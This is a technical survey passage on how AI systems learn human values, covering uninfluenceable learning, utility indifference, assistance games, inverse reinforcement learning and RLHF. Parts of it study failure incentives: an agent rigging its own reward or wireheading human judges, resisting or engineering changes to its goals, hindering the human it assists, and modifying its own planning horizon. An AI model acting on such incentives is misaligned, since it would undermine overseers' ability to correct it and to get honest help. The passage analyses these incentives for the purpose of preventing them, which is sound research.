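The better agent in the grid follows a counterfactual rule, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write one itself. If its goal is instead the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on, it learns nothing about that function by writing its own.

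This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but it needs a definition of the imagined situation. An agent that pursues "what the mother would say" needs a correct idea of who counts as the mother and what counts as asking. Making the process uninfluenceable also conflicts with letting people correct it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to be able to correct even the rules by which the AI learned from them. It's hard to see how programmers could have all of that freedom without giving the agent some reason to influence how they use it.

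*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick test for such designs, in which an AI that learns to flag handwritten 9s from human corrections also has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button has a positive expected value for the AI, the design is faulty, however harmless the task. The essay suggests fixing this by having the AI predict its future lessons with a model that leaves out the AI's influence on them.

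Armstrong's 2015 alternative was to pay the agent for accepting new values. Suppose the desk robot expects to score 40 by its present utility function, and would expect to score 10 by a new one. When it switches, it receives a constant 30 points, so it expects 40 either way. It then has no reason to bring about the switch or prevent it. In general, when the agent changes from u to v, its new utility is

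v − E(v, given the switch) + E(u, given no switch)

plus constants from earlier switches. The two expected values cancel the gain or loss from changing.

This is easier to specify than the condition on probabilities, but such an agent doesn't care what it will value later. Before its utility function changes, it would destroy any amount of what it is about to value for a tiny gain under its current function. It also has no incentive to learn, so it might let the mechanism that updates its utility function break down. The value learner avoids both problems if its probabilities are right, because it already gives some weight to every utility function it might later adopt.

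### What the equations leave out

The value learner's formula fits on one line because the designers have to supply most of its content. They choose which utility functions go in the pool, the starting probability of each, and the rule for what counts as evidence. If the right utility function is missing from the pool, no feedback will raise its probability.

There may also be no right function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that agents of this kind assume a person has a utility function and are uncertain only about which one it is. If the programmer cherishes her notes on Mondays and finds them a nuisance on Fridays, for no reason she would stand by, the robot will still settle on whichever function fits her best. The formula could include functions that change with the day of the week, but it cannot represent the possibility that her wishes are confused.

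The starting probabilities also affect which questions the agent asks. Soares imagined a system that learns what people value from labelled examples and asks about anything the examples leave open. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and only ask whether happy people need to have brains after the programmers have lost interest. In Dewey's formula, a question is worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does. The agent would therefore ask about brains early only if it already thought brains might matter a great deal.

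Nobody could compute the formula directly, because two possible actions and two possible answers for each of 50 sheets give 4^50 futures, or about 10^30. Approximations can bring back the conflict between present and future values. For example, an agent that looks only ten steps ahead will, at the next step, start to care about an eleventh step that it now ignores. By its present standard, it does better if it modifies itself to look nine steps ahead next time, then eight, and so on. *Value learners & wireheading* describes this problem but doesn't give a general solution.

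Even a computable agent with a good pool of utility functions could lose track of what they refer to. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) pointed out that an agent's goals may be defined in terms of its model of the world, and may stop making sense when it replaces that model.

Soares illustrated this with a machine that makes diamond. Its programmers label examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's model of the world. The machine then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon. If the machine is 99.9 percent sure of the new physics, all the outcomes it thinks likely now score zero, so it chooses its actions based only on the remaining 0.1 percent chance that the old physics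 is true.

A person would say that a nucleus with six protons is what everyone had meant by carbon. Soares suggested that the machine could keep the original examples and work out again what the labels referred to each time its model changed. He thought this was promising but far from a usable method. The problem is probably harder for human values, because words like "person" and "harm" have no agreed definition even in the old model.

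### Machines that keep probabilities over goals

Researchers have since built working agents of this kind, mostly as assistance games. In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows. The machine has to infer it from what the human does. Until recently, these games had at most about ten possible goals. Bayesian versions of inverse reinforcement learning also assign probabilities to possible reward functions.

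*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) greatly enlarged the set of possible goals, to more than 10^400. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the game Minecraft without having seen the plan. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types (including air). A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

A neural network predicts how likely each type of block is at each position in the finished house, based on everything that has happened so far. The assistant uses these 11,000 probabilities instead of a list of goals. The network also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, then uses both predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

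Predicting the goal separately was important. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to learn both what the person wanted and what to do about it from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO variant built 7 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27 percent in the same test. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training.

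The teacher model also came from data. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that it built at a human pace. Models that assumed people build nearly optimally predicted real behaviour badly. With the combined model playing the human, the results on new houses were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
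|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high in one case, the person broke a single block and it removed the other extra blocks. The desk robot would need to generalize in the same way to get from one "No" to a rule about all handwritten notes.

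This is good evidence that an agent can act well on explicit probabilities over a very large number of goals. The agent succeeds partly because the researchers could specify what Dewey had left open. The possible goals are all the arrangements of blocks, the starting probabilities come from a collection of houses, and the recorded sessions show what counts as evidence. The goal is also fixed before the assistant's first move, so the assistant can't change it, and the learning process is uninfluenceable by construction. A real client may change her mind partway through, perhaps because of what the assistant has built.

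To make PPO's training signal less noisy, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this could reintroduce a dangerous incentive, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

They would like to train language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests the finished program has to pass. The assistant would then benefit from asking what the user wants and from looking for bugs she hasn't noticed. Somebody would still have to write tests that capture what she wants, which is much harder for advice than for code.

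In Minecraft, a fixed model played the human during training, but real people can adapt to what they think the machine believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the robot updates its probabilities after each human action, and points out that the right update depends on the person's overall strategy. An uncovered note is probably rubbish if the programmer puts a paperweight on every note she wants to keep, but it gives the robot no information if she never uses the paperweight.

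Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for games that repeat many times. The methods guarantee the human and the AI a total score near 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint strategy would have earned, with a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. They also proved that guaranteeing a better fraction than 63 percent is computationally intractable. The guarantee assumes that the human also follows a learning algorithm, which few programmers will do.

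## Inferring goals from what people do

A value learner needs a rule for what counts as evidence about its utility function, and Dewey left that rule to the designers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) provides a rule for using people's actions as evidence. The desk robot can watch the programmer tidy the desk herself and work out which rewards would explain what she does, without waiting for her to say "No".

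### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell started with the easiest case, in which the robot knows what the programmer would do in every situation and how each action changes the world. The robot also assumes that she always acts optimally.

Let R list the reward of each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward of 1 is worth only γ if it comes one step later. Let P contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when she takes her usual action. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so the list of values V satisfies

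V = R + γPV, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. If she did something else in some state, she would still collect that state's reward, and only the next state would change. Her policy is therefore optimal if and only if her usual action always leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Ng and Russell's condition, as The Gradient gives it, is that for every other action a, with probabilities P_a,

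(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state.

Suppose the notes are either on the desk or in the bin, and the programmer decides every hour where they will be for the next hour. She always chooses the desk, even when somebody has put the notes in the bin. The condition then reduces to R(desk) ≥ R(bin). Rewards of 1 for the desk and 0 for the bin satisfy it, and so do 100 and 99, or 0 and −5.

Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it. If every state has zero reward, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal. Zero reward therefore fits any behaviour, and the robot learns nothing from it.

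Among the solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that made the observed action beat the next best one by as much as possible, and they capped the rewards so that the gap couldn't grow without limit. They also preferred small rewards, with zero in most states, so they subtracted a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds the best R.

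With rewards capped at 1 and −1, the robot in this example would maximise

2 × (R(desk) − R(bin)) − λ × (|R(desk)| + |R(bin)|)

The factor of 2 appears because the gap counts once for each state. If λ is below 2, the answer is 1 for the desk and −1 for the bin, and if λ is above 2, it is zero reward again. The first answer correctly ranks the desk above the bin, but the designer's cap alone determines the size of the gap. An optimal programmer would behave the same way whether she slightly preferred to have her notes or would be devastated to lose them. The robot needs to know which, because it has to weigh the notes against a clear desk.

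The robot will usually have seen only samples of the programmer's behaviour, in a world with too many states to list. For this case, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether a sheet is handwritten. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and finds the best policy for them. It then picks new weights under which the programmer does better than every policy found so far, and repeats.

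### Matching an expert without recovering her goals

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner may not need the true reward function. They assumed that an expert maximises a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For a driver, the features might be the time spent tailgating and in each lane. If a car matches the driver's average on every feature, it earns the same total reward as she does, whatever the weights are. They proved that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance after a small number of rounds, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function.

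This is useful for copying a skill, but it relies on the list of features. A robot that matches how often the programmer keeps yellow paper may still throw away her notes if "handwritten" isn't on the list.

Many different mixtures of behaviour have the same averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. In a predictable environment, the probability of a whole route is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This single distribution over complete sequences of decisions suits noisy data from real drivers.

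Suppose a left turn leads to one route home, a right turn leads to two, and all three routes are equally good. Maximum entropy treats each route as a whole and gives it a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential to each turn separately gives the left route one half and the others one quarter each.

On real journeys, the gain was small. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the maximum-entropy model matched 78.8 percent of drivers' routes on average, compared with 77.3 percent for a model of individual turns. A model that assumed drivers minimise their travel time matched 72.4 percent.

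### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function. They instead assigned a probability to every possible reward function, so their learner closely resembles Dewey's agent, which has a pool of utility functions.

The learner starts with a prior probability P(R) for each reward function. Its teacher model makes better actions exponentially more likely, as in the formula that Jeon and colleagues later used for choices in general:

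P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and β is again her reliability. After observing actions a₁ to a_k in states s₁ to s_k, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R)

Suppose the desk robot sees the programmer pick up a handwritten note and keep it. Her two options have the same values as when she stopped the robot in the first desk example, so with β = 1 the probability of W again rises from 10 to 29 percent.

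The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Keeps the note if W is true | Keeps the note if W is false | W after one kept note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 21% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 29% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 11.9% | 48% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 0.7% | 94% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.005% | 99.96% |

Yudkowsky filled this part of his 2001 design with invented numbers. His figure of 0.01 percent for a mistaken objection corresponds to a β of about 9.2 here, meaning the programmer almost never makes a mistake that loses her even one point. β is still a guess, but the exponential model replaces a separate guess for every situation with one number, which researchers can estimate by watching people whose goals they already know.

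With β = 1, three kept notes raise W to 85 percent and five raise it to 99 percent, assuming that each decision is independent and the programmer's policy doesn't change. If she kept all five without looking at them because she was in a hurry, they amount to a single observation.

The model is also much more sensitive to a discarded note than to a kept one. If W is true, discarding a note is a five-point mistake, which should happen less than 1 percent of the time. Seeing it once lowers the probability of W from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and it then takes five kept notes to raise it back above the robot's threshold of 17 percent. In the exponential model, large mistakes are always rarer than small ones, but real people also make large mistakes, for example because two sheets stuck together.

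The prior can express what the designers know about a task. For tasks where few states matter, Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior that favours rewards near zero. For adventure games, they used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the single most probable reward function under a particular prior that favours small rewards.

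To choose its actions, the learner can average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this minimises the expected loss. After one note is kept, throwing the next one away has an average reward of 1 − 6 × 0.29, or about −0.75, so the robot keeps it. Unlike Dewey's agent, this learner plans as if its probabilities will never change, so it never has a reason to ask a question.

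The average is hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it with a random walk through the possible reward functions that spends more time on the more probable ones. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of deliberately imperfect simulated experts: one that had stopped learning before it found the best policy, and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's. These experiments show that the method tolerates some kinds of imperfection, but they used no human experts.

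### Statements, corrections and silence as choices

Jeon and colleagues extended the exponential formula from demonstrations to other kinds of feedback, under the name "reward-rational implicit choice". For the desk robot, the options might look like this:

| What the programmer does | What else she could have done | What the robot infers she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a note while tidying | Thrown it away | The note on the desk to the note in the bin |
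| Picks one of two recorded clearings | Picked the other | The clearing she picked |
| Pushes the robot's arm away from the bin | Pushed it in any other direction | The new path to those that other pushes would have caused |
| Types "Keep handwritten notes" | Typed any other instruction | The average result of obeying this instruction to that of obeying the others |
| Rates the robot −1 | Rated it +1 | What she expected to what it did |
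| Lets the robot carry on | Switched it off | The robot's plan to stopping |

The second row, which has two options, gives the comparison formula used in RLHF. A hand-written reward function also fits the scheme, because its designer chose it for how well it worked in the situations she had in mind. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the true reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities. With β = 1, one kept note and one "No" together raise the probability of W to about 60 percent.

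The type of feedback a programmer chooses is also informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have typed a correction, the matter was probably urgent. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback "meta-choice".

Silence is surprisingly strong evidence under this formula. If the programmer sees the robot about to throw a note away and does nothing, W falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, compared with 4.8 percent in Yudkowsky's table. The formula assumes that she is watching and has decided not to stop the robot. If she is watching only half the time, her silence lowers W only to 6 percent.

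A programmer affirmation fits the scheme too. Let X again be throwing away handwritten notes. The programmer can type "X is unFriendly", type "X is Friendly", or type nothing. The robot keeps the note if she types "X is unFriendly" and throws it away otherwise. With β = 1, she types "X is unFriendly" 98.7 percent of the time if W is true and 15.5 percent of the time if W is false. Her objection therefore raises the probability of W from 10 to 41 percent.

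The kept note raised it to only 29 percent. The difference arises because the robot now counts two ways of letting the note be thrown away, which makes an accidental objection less likely. Jeon and colleagues warn that a list of options the robot never observes is risky because the list may be wrong. Here, adding a redundant sentence to the list moves the answer by 12 percentage points, even though nothing about the notes or the programmer has changed.

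The formula also rules out Yudkowsky's original table, in which the programmer fails to object to 10 percent of unFriendly actions but objects to only 0.01 percent of Friendly ones. With β at about 0.58, she misses 10 percent of unFriendly actions but wrongly objects 22 percent of the time. With β at about 8.5, she wrongly objects only 0.01 percent of the time but misses practically nothing. No single β gives both of the table's error rates, though it is quite plausible that a programmer would often be distracted but hardly ever object by mistake.

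The formula leaves out two features of Yudkowsky's 2001 design. It is about rewards, so it doesn't cover claims about how the world works, such as "Curiosity leads to discoveries." Yudkowsky's AI also took the programmer's statements as evidence that they were true. The formula instead assumes that she picks her words for their effect on the robot, so she is likely to type a false statement if it would make the robot behave better, and the robot should expect this.

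### Why simplicity can't separate values from mistakes

Everything so far assumes a teacher model. It would be better to learn the teacher model and the reward function together from behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this fails. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of her biases and mistakes. Their argument goes as follows:

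1. Suppose the robot already knows what the programmer would do in every situation. Watching her any longer can't teach it anything.
2. Any reward function fits this behaviour if one pairs it with a suitable planner. For example, she may want her notes destroyed and have a planner that makes her keep them regardless.
3. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
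4. Some absurd pairs are almost exactly that simple. She may want nothing and just act as she does. She may want to do whatever she does, and succeed perfectly. Or she may hate everything she does, and be perfectly irrational.
5. Reversing both parts of the correct explanation gives another pair that fits. It is about as simple as the correct one, and it has her wanting the opposite of everything she really wants.
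6. The correct explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of her biases is in each situation.

Suppose the correct explanation takes 1,000 more bits to describe than "she wants nothing and just acts as she does". A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so it makes the correct explanation 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the other. More observations can't change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

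The first five steps are solid, provided the programming language isn't a strange one chosen to make the right answer short. Armstrong and Mindermann present the sixth as a conjecture, citing evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements. But the fifth step alone is a serious problem, because a robot can't safely act on what a person wants if it can't tell that from the opposite.

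This kind of ambiguity is harmless in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum essay, points out that if two theories of gravity always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one an engineer uses. But it matters which wishes a robot attributes to its programmer, because the robot would use them to decide what to do with her notes.

Better prediction therefore doesn't solve the problem, because even a language model that perfectly predicted what people write would need a further assumption to separate what they want from what they get wrong. Using IRL to find out what goals a language model has runs into a similar difficulty. The model is a policy whose actions are the next pieces of text, and it normally gives every piece a nonzero probability. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any policy of this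 kind fits the exponential model for some reward function. So finding a reward function that fits is not evidence that the language model has a goal.

People often agree when they infer what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. The exponential teacher model is one such assumption. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that once an algorithm knows how a person is irrational, it can deduce her preferences from her behaviour.

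### When the model of the person is right, and when it is slightly wrong

That conclusion is a little too strong, since Ng and Russell assumed a known, perfectly rational planner and still couldn't rule out zero reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if either the exponential model or the maximum-entropy model is correct, unlimited observation reveals how the person would rank every policy in that environment. Under the assumption of perfect rationality, observation doesn't reveal this ranking, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently.

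An imperfect teacher is therefore more informative than a perfect one. If the programmer always keeps her notes, the robot learns only that she prefers keeping them. If she keeps them 99.3 percent of the time and β is 1, the robot can calculate that losing a note lowers her reward by about 5, because ln(0.993 / 0.007) is about 5.

Some ambiguity remains even then, and it matters when the environment changes. Ng and Russell had justified IRL on the grounds that a reward function is the most transferable description of a task. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that none of the standard teacher models guarantees that a learned reward function will transfer. If the effects of actions or the discount factor change, optimizing the learned reward may produce the wrong policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed how to resolve the ambiguity for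 one class of problems by observing people with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. This doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which already assumes that the programmer's behavior in every situation is known.

In practice, the teacher model will be wrong. The 2022 results are fairly encouraging about random mistakes. A learner that assumes the exponential model will still find the right policy if the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if her mistakes don't fit that model. A learner that assumes perfect rationality doesn't tolerate such mistakes. Under the exponential model, a wrong β doesn't change the ranking of policies, because doubling β halves all the inferred rewards. The error would matter if the robot had to weigh the programmer's rewards against somebody else's, which is the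 problem of scale that Wei Dai raised with Freeman.

The results for the discount factor are much worse. In 2022, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function. Two years later, they proved that this isn't guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor.

For example, suppose the programmer's discount factor is 0.98, but the robot assumes 0.99. Take a reward function that fits her behaviour, and add 99 points for putting a note in a drawer, −1 for each later step it stays there, and −100 for taking it out. With a discount factor of 0.99, these additions cancel exactly, because leaving the note in the drawer forever subtracts 99 points in total, and so does taking it out one step later. The robot therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether the additions belong in her reward function. If the designers then correct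 the discount factor to 0.98 but keep learned rewards that include the additions, leaving the note there forever subtracts only 49 points. The robot now gains 50 points for every note it leaves in the drawer, ten times what the programmer would lose if it threw the note in the bin.

Errors about the effects of actions cause the same trouble. Suppose the robot believes that a thrown sheet misses the bin 1 percent of the time. It can't distinguish a reward of 1 for every throw from a reward of −100 for a hit and 10,000 for a miss, since both average 1. If the true rate is 2 percent, the second reward function makes each throw worth 102 on average.

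A learner that prefers small rewards would reject both of these examples, so they show what can go wrong rather than what usually happens. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designers would then have to be sure that the restricted set still includes the true reward function.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. With β = 1, a programmer who gains 0.01 by keeping a note keeps it 50.25 percent of the time, and one who loses 0.01 keeps it 49.75 percent of the time. The robot would need tens of thousands of observations to tell them apart. A programmer whose choices are this close to even may still have a lot to lose. A very careless one, with a β of 0.002, would also keep notes 50.25 percent of the time if each were worth 5 to her.

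### Adding assumptions about people

Researchers have mostly responded by making the teacher model more realistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews these attempts. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them put things off, and Singh and colleagues modelled people who are sensitive to risk.

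Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 plus its delay, here in days. Suppose filing her notes is worth −3 points to the programmer on the day she does it and 5 points the day after. Filing them today is worth −3 + 5/2 = −0.5, so she doesn't. Filing them tomorrow is worth −3/2 + 5/3, or about +0.17, so she plans to. When tomorrow comes, she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. A robot that uses the usual exponential model will conclude that she doesn't want her notes filed, while one that accounts for hyperbolic discounting can infer that she does.

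To reach this conclusion, the second robot needs both a psychological fact and a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. It has to assume that her plan is what she wants and the delay is a mistake, when it could just as well regard the plan as wishful thinking. Most people would probably accept this assumption for filing, but they would disagree about whether it holds for somebody who always plans to give up smoking tomorrow.

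Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong model of the teacher can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. For example, if the programmer leaves a note on the desk because the drawer is locked, a robot that doesn't know about the lock will infer that she prefers the desk. Freedman and colleagues showed that this kind of mistake is sometimes catastrophic.

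Designers can also learn the teacher model from data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn it and the reward function in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties. AssistanceZero, a Minecraft assistant from 2025, had an easier task. Its designers recorded people building from a known plan, so they only had to learn how the goal led to the behaviour. Knowing the goal avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Nobody can do the same for all of a person's values, because there is no complete description of them to compare with her behaviour.

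*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* raises the problem that even a good model of how people act on their own may fail once they know a robot is learning from them. For example, the programmer might stop tidying because she expects the robot to do it.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the process that produces the behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and call because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. Both motives lead to the same call, but through different calculations. Reading the calculation would show which motive she had, if one could be sure what each part of it stood for. Yudkowsky's AI would have had the same trouble identifying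 the shapers behind a person's judgements.

Skalse and Abate also suggest combining IRL with other sources of evidence. For example, somebody could show the programmer a filed stack of notes and an unfiled one, and ask which she would rather have. Her answer is also behaviour, so the robot still has to assume that it reflects what she wants, but this assumption is more plausible than the assumption that she never puts off her filing.

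## Training on human comparisons (RLHF)

When the programmer chooses between a filed stack of notes and an unfiled one, the robot gets a single comparison. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a training method from such comparisons, made by raters who didn't need to know how the method worked.

### How comparisons become a reward

The method trains a policy and a reward predictor, which assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. Both are neural networks. Three processes run at the same time:

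1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that she can't tell.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward predictor to fit her answers. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards the pairs she couldn't judge.

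The third process uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the exponential teacher model with two options. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, then

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor to make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

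Suppose 100 raters compare a clip in which the desk robot keeps a handwritten note with one in which it throws the note away, and 90 prefer the first. The best fit gives odds of 9 to 1, so the difference in predicted reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. Rewards of 102.2 and 100 fit the answers as well as 2.2 and 0 do, because only the difference matters, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to average zero. The answers also don't show which moment in the clip earned the reward. In a clip of 25 steps, the predictor could give each step about 0.09 or give the whole 2.2 to the step where the robot puts the note down.

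The plain formula works poorly with careless raters. If the predicted difference is 10, a wrong choice should happen about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a single slip can greatly distort the rewards. The 10 percent allowance for random answers limits this distortion by giving each clip at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen. The slip then adds about 3 to the loss that training minimises, instead of 10. In the desk example, five votes on each side count as noise with the allowance, which leaves 85 against 5 and raises the fitted difference to ln 17, or about 2.8. The examples below leave the allowance out.

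### One number for the note

The figure of 2.2 reflects only how often raters preferred keeping the note, not why they wanted it kept. It would be the same if 90 raters always preferred keeping the note and ten never did, if all 100 raters wavered and chose keeping it nine times out of ten, or if 9,000 out of 10,000 raters preferred keeping it. After 90 objections in 100, Dewey's value learner would assign W a probability close to 1 if it modeled each rater as right 90 percent of the time. For the reward predictor, more comparisons in the same proportion would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

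Now the robot picks up a typed letter with a signature in ink. Suppose the raters have compared only handwritten notes, which 90 percent would keep, and plain printouts, which 90 percent would throw away. At least three simple rules fit these answers perfectly:

| Rule the predictor has learned | Note: keeping minus binning | Printout: keeping minus binning | Signed letter: keeping minus binning | Predicted share who would keep the letter |
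|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep anything with ink on it | +2.2 | −2.2 | +2.2 | 90% |
| Ink and print count equally, in opposite directions | +2.2 | −2.2 | 0 | 50% |
| Throw away anything with print on it | +2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | 10% |

What happens to the letter depends on how the network generalises, which the comparisons don't determine. Christiano and colleagues partly remedied this by training an ensemble, usually of three predictors, each on a different random sample of the answers. The system averaged their predictions to get the reward. To choose questions, it considered ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the predictors disagreed most. If the three predictors had learned the three rules in the table, they would disagree about the letter, and a person would soon see a clip of it.

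If all three had learned the same rule, they would agree about the letter, and the system would have no particular reason to ask about it. Christiano and colleagues called this method of choosing questions a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Dewey's agent does.

### Backflips, Atari and endless Pong

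Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment with human feedback needed 30 minutes to five hours of their time. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 comparisons for each game covered about 0.55 percent of that. At the US minimum wage, the human labour cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. On one task, in which a four-legged robot had to run, comparisons from human raters worked better than computer-generated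 ones. The raters were told to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With computer-generated answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but fell short of it on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human answers, it failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the comparable reinforcement learner, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human raters came from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

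The method also taught agents behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned to keep its car level with the traffic from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes of scenery confused it.

These experiments mostly tested whether people could pass on an already stated goal. The researchers told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and listed what counted as better in each task. Atari raters also played the game for five minutes first. For the new behaviours, the researchers made the comparisons themselves. Learning what raters themselves value is harder, because they may disagree or have no settled view.

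Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The predictor then learned only part of the true reward, because it was trained only on early, clumsy behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same volley endlessly. A desk robot could fail similarly. If its first attempts scatter paper on the floor, the raters will mostly reward it for not dropping things, and it may learn to leave the desk alone. Fresh comparisons would correct this, because the raters would then see the robot doing nothing.

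### From clips to text

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained small networks from scratch. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied human feedback to language models that had already been trained on a great deal of text. Training a model to continue text in a given style took only 5,000 human judgments of which of four continuations was best. On summarization, raters preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written references, but not to those of a program that copied the first three sentences of the article.

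A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported better summaries from a larger set of comparisons. People preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by humans and to those of much larger models trained only on examples. The models had learned from Reddit posts, but also summarised news articles nearly as well as people did. People also rated the results of training on human comparisons above those of training on ROUGE, a standard automatic score.

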